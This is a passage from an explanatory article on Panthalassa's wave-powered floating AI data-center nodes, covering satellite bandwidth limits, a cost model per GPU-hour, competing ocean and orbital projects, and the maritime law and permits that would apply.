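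Image generation would badly strain the upload. If each of the 104 GPUs in 13 DGX B300 servers made a 1-megabyte picture every five seconds, together they would produce about 170 megabits a second, at least seven times what a ship's antenna typically sends. Analyzing live video would strain the download instead, because 25 cameras sending 4 megabits a second each would fill a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Generating video needs somewhat less bandwidth than its file sizes suggest, because each clip takes so much computing. If a GPU needs a minute to make a 3-megabyte clip, the same 104 GPUs would send about 42 megabits a second, which is too much for one antenna, but three or four could carry it.

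### Why training across nodes is so much harder

In ordinary training, each group of GPUs calculates changes to the model's weights at every step, and all the groups combine their changes before starting the next one. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, each group's changes take up 2 terabytes. A node uploading at 20 megabits a second would need more than nine days to send its changes for a single step.

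A DGX B300 has eight network ports for this traffic, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. Together they are 320,000 times as fast as that upload. Connections inside a rack are even faster. Those between the GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 carry 260 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA. Companies that want to train across several sites also build fast links between them. Google was upgrading its sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, which are about 15 miles apart, with high-bandwidth fiber, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

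Live in the Future blames Starlink's delay and claims nodes would have to exchange these changes in under a millisecond. But researchers have found ways to train with long delays. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of GPUs each train their own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. In the team's experiments on small models, with up to 400 million weights, eight groups matched conventional training while communicating 500 times less.

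A model with a trillion weights would still involve too much data for the nodes. A run of 100,000 steps that combined changes every 500 steps would need 200 exchanges. At nine days each, the uploads alone would take about five years, or more than seven months if the data were compressed to an eighth of its size. Each node would also need several times as much memory for training as for running the finished model. Sheldon-Coulson acknowledges that the nodes are unsuitable for training that needs 100-megawatt clusters tightly connected in one place.

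Sheldon-Coulson wants to sell computing for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and a program scores the attempts. A training cluster on land would use the scores to adjust the model's weights. Nodes could generate the attempts independently and, because these are mostly text, send them to shore cheaply. He expects this work to need more energy than the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

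Sending updated weights to the nodes is difficult. Each time the cluster on land adjusts the weights, the model practicing on the node falls further out of date. A large cluster can make several adjustments an hour, but a trillion-weight model takes 22 hours to reach a node. Sending a new copy every day would also use about 30 terabytes per node each month, which would cost around $30,000 at 2025 prices.

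Reinforcement learning can tolerate some delay. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on GPUs in different places connected over the internet. Each new version of the model was about 62 gigabytes and took around 14 minutes to distribute. Training worked even though many of the attempts at problems used for training came from versions a few steps old. At 100 megabits a second, the same file would take about 83 minutes to reach a node, so reinforcement learning at sea is plausible for models of this size. For a trillion-weight model, Panthalassa would have to send only the weights that had changed or train a small adapter, and it has yet to demonstrate either at sea.

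### Many nodes, one service

The computer architect Benjamin Lee has raised doubts about the bandwidth of the satellite links and the coordination of work across many nodes. The company responds that most jobs need little coordination. Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that customers can largely think of the fleet as many independent clusters, but in remarks repeated by TechRadar he said the systems "work together basically as a data center". Both descriptions are fair for thousands of separate requests, which a gateway can hand out to whichever nodes are free, but they conflict if a customer needs the whole fleet for one task.

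Lee's objection is strongest for a model too large for one node. In principle, one node could run the first half of the model and send its intermediate results to another. But for a model of Kimi K2's design, those results are about 14 kilobytes per token, compared with 4 bytes for the finished text. At 10,000 tokens a second, the first node would have to send more than 1.1 gigabits a second. The link would also delay every token, because the second node has to finish one of a user's tokens before the first can start that user's next one. With 100 milliseconds for each exchange, no user could receive more than 10 tokens a second.

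Nodes close together can also communicate directly by radio, and Sheldon-Coulson says Panthalassa can already provide this. Direct links would shorten the delay and let one node pass new weights to its neighbors. But the Earth's curvature blocks the line of sight between two antennas 10 meters above the water once they are about 23 kilometers apart, and waves would shorten that range. Drifting nodes would have to stay within range without colliding. Sheldon-Coulson calls the radio links a minor part of the plan for now.

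Bandwidth could still become a problem for a large fleet of independent nodes, because antennas in the same region share satellites. Matching a gigawatt data center would take 5,000 Ocean-4 nodes, which would send 32 gigabits a second in total if each produced 200,000 tokens a second. Each V2 Mini satellite that Starlink was launching in 2025 could receive roughly 7 gigabits a second from all its users combined, so the fleet would constantly fill the upload capacity of about five satellites. Few other customers compete for capacity in mid-ocean, and SpaceX has designed its next satellites to receive more than 20 times as much. Spreading the nodes over a wide area would also help, but it would put most of them out of radio range of one another.

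### Storms and dependence on Starlink

In bad weather, a node has plenty of power but a worse connection. Heavy rain absorbs some of the radio signal, and a rocking hull makes it harder for the antenna to follow satellites that cross the sky in minutes. The antenna steers its beam electronically to help with tracking, but when the node sits in a trough, a high crest can block satellites near the horizon.

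Short breaks in the connection would do little harm to batch work. An hour of text at 10,000 tokens a second is 144 megabytes, which the node could store and then send in about a minute at 20 megabits a second. But if customers were waiting for answers, the gateway would have to send their questions to another node, which would require spare capacity outside the storm.

A failure of the whole satellite network would cut off every node at once, and spare nodes would not help. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours. Operators of large data centers on land usually guard against outages by using fiber from more than one company. Space Capital, a venture firm that lists Panthalassa among its investments, says the nodes connect "primarily through Starlink", which does not rule out a second network.

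Starlink's owner may also become a competitor. SpaceX, which recently went public, is pitching investors on data centers in orbit, as Forbes Japan reported in November 2026. These would use solar-powered satellites to process information and send the results to Earth. SpaceX could then sell computing to the same customers as Panthalassa while setting the price of Panthalassa's connection. A long contract could protect Panthalassa from price increases for a time, but it would also have to cover priority during congestion, because slow service could drive customers away just as a high price could.

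The alternatives include Eutelsat's OneWeb and Amazon's newer network, which both use low orbits. Geostationary satellites could serve as a backup. They stay about 36,000 kilometers above one point on the equator, so each exchange takes at least half a second. That would be too slow for conversation but fast enough for collecting finished batch work and sending steering commands.

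## What the computing would cost, and the alternatives

A node would replace the power supply and building that a data center on land has to wait for. Panthalassa's investors expect this to be quick and cheap because a node needs no undersea cable, grid connection or land, and a factory can mass-produce the steel hulls. But chips account for most of the cost of AI computing, and they cost as much at sea as on land. A cheap hull therefore helps only if the node can keep its chips running nearly all the time.

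### Cable, queue and land

According to TechSpot, Bryson Robertson estimates that a few miles of undersea power cable cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and says that laying it can use up a project's budget before anyone has proved the technology.

PacWave South, Oregon's new wave energy test site, is an example of how this happens. Four cables connect the site, about seven miles offshore, to a facility in Newport (KLCC, *Oregon State University’s wave energy testing facility is ready to begin operations*, 2026). According to McDermott's *Wave energy testing site opens off Oregon* (2026), the US Department of Energy has put nearly $150 million into siting and construction since 2016. That is well above OPB's figure of $80 million for the site and somewhat below Robertson's estimate.

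PacWave South can take up to 20 megawatts, so the federal money comes to about $7.5 million per megawatt, though some of it paid for permits and buildings. At the end of August the site had not generated any electricity. No machines had arrived, because their developers were waiting for delayed federal funding.

Data centers on land have to wait for a grid connection, and local opposition adds to the delay. 袁 (2026), in *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海*, reports that restrictions had affected more than 500 new data center projects in the United States by August. But developers on land can avoid the wait for the grid by generating power on site, usually with gas, so Panthalassa is competing with those generators as well as with the grid. Climate Solutions News' *Drogue Raises $20m to Power Floating Data Centres With Ocean Heat* (2026) mentions that one company, TAR, has raised money to build off-grid power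 for data centers in six months.

Sheldon-Coulson also cites land use, telling Latitude Media that a node and its share of the factory take up about a hundredth of the space per unit of power that other energy sources do on average. When his interviewer objected that this couldn't be true of natural gas, he acknowledged that solar farms and hydroelectric reservoirs dominate the average. Gas plants are compact, so the comparison helps Panthalassa mainly against solar.

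### The factory in Vancouver

Panthalassa can now test Clay Dumas's argument that growth would depend only on the size of the factory at its plant in Vancouver, Washington, which opened on 6 November. OPB describes the plant as the company's first attempt to move from building nodes one at a time to an assembly line, and as a test of whether the company can repeat the process at factories around the world.

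The hull's simple shapes should make production easier. Panthalassa also makes its own turbines, generators and power electronics, so it depends on fewer suppliers for custom parts. It has not published how many nodes the factory can make in a year. In June 2025 it expected the pilot line to be partly running in January and fully running in the spring, according to TBPN Digest. The ribbon-cutting came about half a year after that, although a line can start work before its official opening.

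If each Ocean-4 node produced its planned 200 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt data center would need 500 nodes and a one-gigawatt data center would need 5,000. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe designed for OpenAI's use, has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Replacing one building would take 750 Ocean-4 nodes, and replacing the campus would take 6,000. The larger nodes planned for the Southern Hemisphere would halve those numbers if they produced 400 kilowatts each.

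A factory that finished one Ocean-4 node a week would add about 10 megawatts a year. To add a gigawatt a year, it would have to finish about 14 a day. Car plants turn out vehicles much faster than that, but a node is taller than most office buildings and has to leave by water.

Panthalassa's long-term ambition is far larger. In 2025 it estimated that a factory costing about as much as a battery "gigafactory" could produce 20 gigawatts of capacity a year. At 400 kilowatts per node, that is 50,000 nodes a year, or 137 a day. If each contained 250 tonnes of steel (a rough estimate explained below), a year's nodes would use 12.5 million tonnes, around 15 percent of annual American steel production. Filling them with servers would cost about $600 billion at current prices.

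Long before then, chips, steel, coatings and deep water near the factory would limit growth more than the factory's size. Dumas's argument holds much better for the first few hundred nodes, when the company's main problem will be learning to build them quickly.

### What a node costs to build

Panthalassa estimates that a full-scale node costs $1 million to $1.5 million to manufacture, according to Latitude Media. The article compares this with an average of $10.7 million per megawatt for data centers in 2025, from the property company JLL. Per megawatt, the hull and its power plant would cost $2.5 million to $3.75 million at 400 kilowatts per node, or $5 million to $7.5 million at 200 kilowatts.

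Both results are still below JLL's figure, which covers a building with its electrical and cooling equipment but not the servers or a power plant. But the company's estimate leaves out logistics and maintenance, the costs most likely to be higher at sea.

Steel makes up about half the cost of a node without batteries, Sheldon-Coulson says. The turbine, generator and power electronics account for about a quarter, and marine coatings for a little less. A battery that could run the computers for two to four hours would cost about as much as the steel. He didn't specify whether the $1 million to $1.5 million includes a battery.

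The hull's size allows a rough check of the company's cost estimate. A sphere 20 meters across on a tube 4 meters wide and 70 meters long has a surface of about 2,100 square meters. It would weigh about 250 tonnes before any stiffening if made of steel plate 15 millimeters thick. If steel accounts for half of the estimate, Panthalassa expects to pay $2,000 to $3,000 per finished tonne, roughly the cost of the steel tubes under offshore wind turbines. That is a reasonable target for an established factory.

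Shipyards charge much more for a single machine. In 2018 a yard in Portland had a $6.5 million contract to build an 826-ton wave energy buoy rated at 1.25 megawatts, according to *Portland Shipyard Building Wave of the Future* (Brunell, 2018). That is about $7,900 a ton, not adjusted for eight years of inflation. At that price the steel for a 250-tonne node would cost about $2 million, more than Panthalassa expects to pay for the whole machine. The company therefore needs its assembly line to cut the price of steelwork by about two thirds.

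### A cost model

The cost of running one GPU for an hour at sea is the yearly cost of the node divided by the number of hours its GPUs work:

cost per GPU-hour = (aₕH + a꜀C + S + L + I) / (N × 8,760 × u)

H is the price of the hull with its power plant, and C is the price of the servers. S, L and I are the yearly costs of servicing, the satellite link and insurance. N is the number of GPUs, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and u is the share of those hours in which the GPUs run. The factors aₕ and a꜀ convert H and C into equal yearly payments. Each factor equals r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the number of years the equipment lasts.

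The example below uses a 400-kilowatt node, the size Sheldon-Coulson considers most economical. It could carry 25 DGX B300 servers, with 200 GPUs in total, and leave about 37 kilowatts for everything else. At an assumed $500,000 each, the servers would cost $12.5 million. The example also assumes that the hull costs $1.25 million, the middle of the company's range, and lasts 15 years, the minimum design life of its coatings. The servers are assumed to last five years, the length of the longest planned voyage, and investors to require a 10 percent return.

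Panthalassa has not published figures for the running costs. The model includes $100,000 a year for servicing, which covers tows and the occasional rescue, and $50,000 for the satellite link, in line with the earlier estimate for moderate traffic. Insurance at 2 percent of the value of the hull and servers adds $275,000. Few insurers have experience with uncrewed machines that carry GPUs, so the actual premium could be much higher.

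For comparison, the land site uses the same servers in a building at JLL's average price, also paid off over 15 years. Electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the site uses 10 percent more power than the servers alone. Staff, repairs and insurance cost $300,000 a year.

| Yearly cost in thousands of dollars | Node | Land site |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 3,298 | 3,298 |
| Hull or building | 164 | 510 |
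| Electricity | Included in hull | 245 |
| Other running costs | 425 | 300 |
| Total | 3,887 | 4,353 |
| Share of the year GPUs run | 90% | 97% |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $2.46 | $2.56 |

On these assumptions the node is about 4 percent cheaper, a difference well within the uncertainty. Its main advantage is that it needs no building, which saves $510,000 a year, about twice the land site's electricity bill. Sheldon-Coulson likewise says the node replaces both the power plant and the data center.

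The servers account for about 91 percent of the purchase price in the model. He told Latitude Media that the node can easily be a tenth to a fifth of the total, especially if the total includes later server replacements, so the model is close to his account. The node's share is lower in the model partly because the model uses expensive, densely packed GPUs.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

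| Change from the base case | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.46 |
| Hull costs $2.5 million | $2.59 |
| Hull costs $5 million | $2.83 |
| Hull lasts 5 years | $2.57 |
| Hull lasts 25 years | $2.45 |
| Same hull carries half as many GPUs | $2.65 |
| Servers cost 10 percent more | $2.69 |
| GPUs run 96 percent of the time | $2.31 |
| GPUs run 70 percent of the time | $3.17 |
| GPUs run 50 percent of the time | $4.44 |
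| Servers last 3 years | $3.56 |

The company could pay twice as much as planned for the hull and still come within 3 cents of the land site's cost. A hull that wore out in 5 years would add only 11 cents, provided the company recovered the servers. But if a node were lost at sea, the company would lose more than $12 million of hardware with it.

The row for half as many GPUs gives a reasonable estimate for Ocean-4 if its hull costs as much as the larger one. The row for more expensive servers matters because Panthalassa can't use standard racks. Sheldon-Coulson says the company will design custom enclosures and racks for specific servers, fill them with nitrogen and seal them. If that work raised the price of the servers by 10 percent, the increase would cost more each year than two hulls.

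### Why idle chips cost so much

Each GPU in the model costs about $16,500 a year, or $1.88 an hour, whether or not it is running. The electricity to run it on land costs about $1,220 a year, or 14 cents an hour. Free electricity would therefore not be worth it if it left the GPU idle for more than about 27 extra days a year.

In this model, the node matches the land site on cost when its GPUs run about 87 percent of the time. That share can't exceed the node's capacity factor, measured here as the average power the waves supply divided by the power the chips need. If the capacity factor is 70 percent, the chips can do at most 70 percent of their possible work. Failed servers and trips to port reduce that further.

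Sheldon-Coulson expects computers on the nodes to be available about 1 percent less of the time than computers on land. His simulations include published failure rates for GPUs, network switches and other parts. In the model, running the GPUs 96 percent of the time would make the node about 10 percent cheaper than the land site.

Summer in the North Pacific would give a much worse result. If output fell to a third for three months, as in the earlier example of a 2-meter sea, and the node ran at full power for the rest of the year, output would average 83 percent of full power and computing would cost about $2.66 per GPU-hour. The company could install fewer chips and keep them busier, but each chip would carry a larger share of the hull's cost. This is a good commercial reason to build the larger fleets for southern seas.

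Expensive chips are also why the company changed its goals. Sheldon-Coulson says it first aimed for electricity at about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, but now accepts a more expensive node in exchange for more running time and a larger battery. In the model, doubling the hull price to $2.5 million pays off if it raises running time from 90 percent to just over 94 percent.

TBPN Digest lists Bitcoin mining as the company's fallback. Mining machines cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $34,000 for the AI servers in the model. A miner therefore loses far less money when its machines stand idle, and its main need is cheap power. Early nodes with an uneven power supply could mine Bitcoin with less financial risk than running AI inference, but they would earn much less.

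The model also implies a limit on how much customers should pay to avoid the grid. If the land site generated its own electricity at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the assumed price, its cost would rise only to about $2.70 per GPU-hour. A company in a hurry can afford expensive gas power, because waiting with idle chips would cost far more. Panthalassa will win customers more easily where local opposition or a shortage of turbines rules out on-site gas power too.

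### "The cheapest green electrons"

At the factory opening, Sheldon-Coulson told OPB that the technology will be "the cheapest green electrons on the planet". He had earlier called it, more broadly, "the cheapest energy on the planet" in CBS News' *Using the ocean to power data centers*. His estimates are more modest. He says the company has designs that would generate power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but that the best balance of price and running time tends to come at 3.5 to 4 cents.

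The investment bank Lazard publishes a widely used comparison of the lifetime costs of new power plants. Its 2025 estimates for the United States, without subsidies, were 3.7 to 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for onshore wind, 3.8 to 7.8 cents for large solar farms, 4.8 to 10.9 cents for efficient gas plants, and 7.0 to 15.7 cents for offshore wind. Panthalassa's 2-cent designs would be cheaper than all of these, but its preferred designs would only match the best American wind and solar sites. In 2021, a Saudi solar project agreed to sell power for about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

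Nearly constant power is worth more than power that stops at sunset. Lazard puts solar with batteries at 5.0 to 13.1 cents, and the batteries cover only a few hours. If a node could supply power more than 90 percent of the time for 4 cents, it would probably be among the cheapest sources of steady renewable electricity. But only machines in the same patch of ocean could use it, so a factory or a city could not buy it.

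Wave power has so far been much more expensive. Live in the Future's *Panthalassa Claims It Can Run AI on Ocean Waves for $0.02/kWh* gives an industry average of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That figure is weak evidence, because so few wave machines have sold electricity that any average must rest mostly on estimates. But even the European Union's target for 2030, 15 euro cents, is about four times Panthalassa's preferred figure.

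Some of that gap comes from cables and moorings, which the node doesn't need. The rest depends on the hull's price and how long it lasts. A 400-kilowatt node running at 90 percent capacity would generate about 3.15 million kilowatt-hours a year. Paying off $1.25 million over 20 years at 8 percent costs $127,000 a year, or 4.0 cents per kilowatt-hour.

That is at the top of Sheldon-Coulson's range, but it covers only manufacturing. Every $31,500 a year spent on towing, repairs or insurance adds a cent. With the model's $100,000 for servicing and $25,000 to insure the hull, power would cost about 8 cents. For power to cost 2 cents, the hull would have to cost about half as much and need no servicing.

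Panthalassa has not published an audited cost for any node, and no customer contract is public. When Latitude Media asked who would buy the computing, Sheldon-Coulson described kinds of work but didn't name any companies. He said Panthalassa was working with several large server makers and chip companies to approve hardware for the nodes.

A large fleet would also need far more money than the company has raised. At the model's prices, a gigawatt of 400-kilowatt nodes would cost about $34 billion, including $31 billion for servers. The roughly $390 million raised in 2026 would pay for only 28 complete nodes, or 11 megawatts, if the company spent all of it on them. Customers or lenders would have to pay for most of the chips, and they will first want to know how often the nodes stop and how many come back.

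### Other ways to put computers at sea

Several companies agree with Panthalassa that the ocean is a good place for computers but have chosen a different source of power or a site closer to land.

| Project | Power | Main difference from a node |
|---|---|---|
| Drogue | Ocean heat | Steady power in warm seas, from a large ship |
| Aikido | Floating wind turbine | Megawatts per platform, moored in one place |
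| DeepGreen | Tides | Predictable power on the seabed near shore |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines | Shore supply or power ship | Technicians can walk aboard |
| Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum | Waves, wind and sun | Small buoys with several power sources |

Drogue, a six-month-old company in Washington, DC, disclosed a $20 million raise in November. It plans to generate power from the temperature difference between the surface and the deep ocean. According to Climate Solutions News, warm surface water first cools the servers and then boils ammonia, and the ammonia gas drives a turbine. Water from about 1,000 meters down, at around 4 degrees Celsius, then turns the ammonia back into liquid.

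The ocean stays warm overnight, so this kind of plant could run its chips around the clock without a large battery. But the temperature difference is small, and even a perfect engine working between 25 and 4 degrees Celsius could convert only about 7 percent of the heat into power. A real plant might net 3 percent after powering its pumps. To supply 1 megawatt of computing, it would have to take in about 33 megawatts of heat, of which the servers would provide only 1. It would also need around 3 cubic meters of cold water per second, drawn up a pipe a kilometer long.

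The method works better at a large scale because of the long pipe and huge flow. Drogue is buying a ship for a prototype of several megawatts, which it plans to send to sea in early 2028. It expects each vessel to stay out for about a decade. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety standards for ships, has given the design preliminary approval. Drogue has not named a location or a customer. A crew could replace failed servers, so Drogue would avoid one of Panthalassa's biggest risks, but crews and supply ships cost money.

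Aikido Technologies, a California company, plans to put servers inside the floating platform of an offshore wind turbine. Its design combines a turbine of 15 to 18 megawatts with a data center of 10 to 12 megawatts. One platform could do the work of 50 or more Ocean-4 nodes. But at a typical capacity factor of about 50 percent, the turbine would average 8 or 9 megawatts and sometimes produce no power. To run all the time, the servers would need batteries and another power source.

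DeepGreen, in Massachusetts, has applied for federal permits to study tidal-powered underwater data centers off Eastport, Maine, and in Alaska's Cook Inlet, according to TechSpot. Tides are easier to predict than waves, and an operator can know years ahead when the current will turn. But it turns about four times a day, and the power drops to zero each time. The power also varies with the cube of the current's speed, so a tide that flows half as fast carries an eighth as much power. Chips running on tidal power alone would be idle too often. Near shore, though, a fiber cable is cheap to lay, and a power cable could supply electricity between tides.

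The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to build or convert a ship and moor it in port, with electricity from shore or a separate power vessel. This avoids the shortage of land and makes repairs easy, but a ship that uses shore power has to wait for a grid connection like any other data center. A power vessel avoids that wait but adds fuel costs and probably harbor emissions.

*Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes plans from other companies, including Samsung Heavy Industries with Mousterian, Seatrium and Atomarine, that range from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. A single 30-megawatt barge would have the capacity of 150 Ocean-4 nodes. *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, 2026) describes Kraaken, a planned 100-megawatt ship that would combine a power plant, a desalination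 plant and a data center.

Ocean Power Technologies in New Jersey and Stratum Holdings in Florida are at an earlier stage. In October they signed a nonbinding letter of intent to explore whether Ocean Power's prototype buoys could support Stratum's AI equipment without a cable. Combining waves, wind and sunlight should reduce the hours without power, as it would for Mocean's planned nodes. But Ocean Power built its business on buoys that run sensors and communications equipment, which need far less electricity than a rack of GPUs.

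A barge or ship near a port looks like the safer purchase for a customer who mainly wants a lot of computing soon, because it uses proven power equipment and standard servers, and a technician can reach it. The node is better for a customer who wants renewable power and has no suitable coast or grid nearby.

### Computers in orbit

Space is another alternative to building data centers on land. Fortune (2026) names Alphabet among the large technology companies looking to put data centers there, and 袁 reports that SpaceX is working with Nvidia on satellites that would carry data-center-class computing.

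Solar panels in orbit can produce power almost continuously. A satellite that circles above the line between day and night stays in sunlight for most of the year, so its chips could run more steadily than those on a wave-powered node. It also doesn't rust or collect marine growth.

Cooling a satellite is harder. A node can pass its heat straight through the hull, but a satellite has no water or air to carry heat away and can only radiate it. At 60 degrees Celsius, radiating 400 kilowatts would take more than 300 square meters of radiator panel, even with both sides facing cold space.

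The largest extra cost is the launch. Suppose a computing satellite, including its panels and radiators, weighed 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplied. Launching 400 kilowatts would mean lifting 8 tonnes. At around $1,500 per kilogram, close to the list price for a full Falcon Heavy rocket, the launch would cost $12 million, about ten times the price of a node. Spread over five years at 10 percent, it would add about $3.2 million a year, almost as much as the servers.

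In 2025 Google's researchers estimated that orbital data centers could compete on cost with those on land only if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching the same 400 kilowatts would cost $1.6 million, not much more than a node, but the operator would still have to build the satellite. SpaceX pays its own launch costs instead of the list price, so it could reach $200 per kilogram before its competitors.

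A node can also return to shore, so one hull could carry three sets of servers over 15 years, and the company could repair or sell the old ones. Operators usually let satellites in low orbit burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives, along with everything on board. A failed launch would destroy the chips before they were used, while a node whose computers failed on the first day could return to the factory if it could still steer.

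## Law, permits and effects on the ocean

Ocean-3 needs no permitting because it has no tether or anchor, according to The Jerusalem Post, which repeats the Wall Street Journal's report. That claim is broadly right about the federal seabed lease that moored wave machines need, but much less certain for other American permits, and it would be wrong in another country's waters.

### Leaving the American coast

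Two federal agencies regulate wave power off the US coast. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) leases the outer continental shelf, the seabed from about 3 nautical miles offshore to 200 or more. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses wave power projects there. Under BOEM's *Guidelines for Activities Requiring Authorization for Renewable Energy Development* (2020), a wave project generally needs a lease if it attaches a device to the seabed, even temporarily. BOEM decides case by case, but this test favors Panthalassa.

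Avoiding these procedures could save years. Licensing PacWave South, the Oregon test site, took about 10 years, partly because it was the first project of its kind, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Issues License to Groundbreaking Wave Energy Testing Facility* (2021). DeepGreen is still applying to FERC for a preliminary permit for its seabed data centers, according to TechSpot's *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home* (2026).

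FERC's rules are less helpful to Panthalassa. Under the *BOEM / FERC Guidelines on Regulation of Marine Hydrokinetic Energy Projects* (2020), a project needs a BOEM lease only if it is attached to the seabed, but it can need a FERC license without being attached. FERC's authority covers projects in navigable waters or on federal land. In 2003 FERC upheld its jurisdiction over a wave project planned for Makah Bay, Washington, and noted that the United States had claimed waters out to 12 nautical miles since 1988. Within that distance, a working node may well need a license. The case for requiring one is much weaker farther out, where the node does not touch federal land or supply a grid.

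FERC exempts short tests of experimental equipment that send no power to the grid. Ocean-3 fits most of that description, but the tests must also be for education or for studies that prepare a license application. Panthalassa expects never to need a license, so it is unclear whether its tests would count as preparation for one. The company could avoid the problem by keeping each node switched off until it is more than 12 miles from shore. Sheldon-Coulson told The Daily Herald that Ocean-2 was off while under tow.

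The prototypes ran close to land, in the Strait of Juan de Fuca. The newspaper's account of the Ocean-2 trial doesn't mention permits. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) worked with federal, state, tribal and local governments to get permits for its research site at Clallam Bay, in the same strait, according to PNNL's *Marine Test Sites*.

The Clean Water Act could also apply, because it counts heat as a pollutant. Beyond 3 nautical miles, its permit program exempts vessels and other floating craft, but Environmental Protection Agency regulations limit the exemption to craft in use as transportation and exclude those used as energy facilities. A working node is arguably an energy facility. No one has tested whether the agency would require a permit for so little heat.

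Before a federal agency issues a permit, it usually has to study the environmental effects and consult wildlife experts. A node that needs no federal permit could go to sea without that study, but American laws against harming marine mammals and endangered species would still apply to the company, even on the high seas.

### Other countries' waters

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on the oceans, gives a country sovereign rights over "the production of energy from the water, currents and winds" within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Those rights apply whether or not the equipment is anchored. If Panthalassa wanted to run nodes 150 miles off Chile, for example, it would need Chile's permission.

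Foreign ships may pass freely through this zone, but a node would generate power as it sailed. Shutting down the computers during the crossing would help, though the hull would still use the waves to move. How a coastal country could treat such a node is untested.

### Ship or installation

Beyond 200 miles, UNCLOS lets all countries use the sea if they show "due regard" for the interests of others. The United States is not a party, but it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds countries through their general practice. It is a party to an older treaty, the 1958 Convention on the High Seas.

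UNCLOS has no specific rules for renewable energy on the high seas. Hutchins (2021), a US Navy lawyer, concludes in *Crafting an International Legal Framework for Renewable Energy on the High Seas* that every country may therefore develop it there. Hutchins rejects two other scholars' argument that the nearest coastal country controls such projects even beyond its zone. If they were right, Panthalassa would need that country's permission even on the high seas.

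The safety rules depend on whether a node is a ship or an installation, and international law doesn't clearly define either. Hutchins compares floating energy devices to oil rigs, which register as vessels while they travel and count as installations once they are in place. A node never anchors or connects to a grid, so it is closer to a ship. American law defines a vessel as a craft that can practically carry people or things over water, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a floating home wasn't one. There is a stronger case for calling a node a vessel, because it steers itself across the ocean carrying computers, even though it is meant to stay in one area for most of its life.

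A ship has one flag state, the country where it is registered, and that country has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, according to a Pew Charitable Trusts paper on seabed mining (2024). UNCLOS requires every ship to have a qualified master and officers, but a node has nobody aboard. The International Maritime Organization's mandatory code for autonomous ships isn't due to take effect until 2032. The main treaty on ship safety exempts ships without mechanical propulsion, an exemption that may cover a node that moves by the shape of its hull.

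Hutchins worries that flag states earn fees from registrations and often supervise badly. According to Construction Digital, Panthalassa is also working with Lloyd's Register and other classification societies, which provide outside technical scrutiny by checking ships against safety standards. These societies focus mainly on whether a structure is safe and give much less attention to its effect on wildlife.

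### The high seas biodiversity treaty

A newer UN treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, protects marine life beyond national waters. Before authorizing an activity under their jurisdiction or control, member countries must ensure that it is assessed, according to IUCN (2026), the international conservation union. If no other body has assessed the activity, the country must screen it, which means doing a preliminary check, if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, a full environmental impact assessment must follow.

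A single node's effects are probably minor, but nobody has monitored a wave-powered data center in mid-ocean, so a member country would almost certainly have to screen the first one under its flag. A fact sheet from OceanExpert lists possible cumulative effects among the factors a country must consider, so a full assessment seems unlikely for one machine and much more likely for a fleet. The country makes the final decision itself.

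The United States signed the High Seas Treaty in September 2023 but isn't bound by it. The treaty went to the Senate in December 2024 and still needs approval by a two-thirds vote, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The High Seas Treaty Takes Effect in January*. A country that has only signed must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the French policy institute IDDRI, but a few nodes would be very unlikely to do that.

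By February, 85 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the National Sea Grant Law Center. *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, a paper in the University of Miami International and Comparative Law Review, warns that companies could avoid the treaty's rules by working through countries that haven't joined. Panthalassa could do so by registering its nodes in the United States, its home country, which hasn't ratified. Registering them abroad to save money might make the treaty apply, since Liberia and Panama, which run two of the largest ship registries, have joined.

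Customary law may still bind the United States. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that it requires the country to prevent pollution and to assess environmental impacts beforehand. The article is about seabed mining, which stirs up plumes of sediment. The argument is much weaker for a node, and the duty would fall on the US government before it reached the company.

Hutchins would go further and put energy projects above the deep seabed under a global authority that would license developers and share the revenue among countries. No such authority exists for wave power. If one were created, Panthalassa would need a new permit and would probably have to pay a new fee.

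### Avoiding collisions

The international collision rules require every vessel to keep a constant lookout, so a crewless node would need cameras, radar and someone on shore to watch them. The node could also do little to avoid an approaching ship because it moves so slowly. A container ship at 20 knots covers 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) in six minutes, while a node at 2 knots moves about 370 meters.

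Ships would have to avoid the node, so it needs good lights, a radar reflector and a radio beacon that broadcasts its position. A drifting hull is easy to mistake for something else. When a tug brought Ocean-2 past Everett, Washington, one onlooker thought it was a capsized sailboat and another thought it was a communications tower, according to The Daily Herald.

Large fleets would be a bigger obstacle. Hutchins warns that energy farms could narrow shipping routes and make naval movements easier to predict. He was referring to anchored farms, and nodes can move aside over several days. But 5,000 nodes spaced a kilometer apart would cover a square about 71 kilometers across.

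### A lost or stolen node

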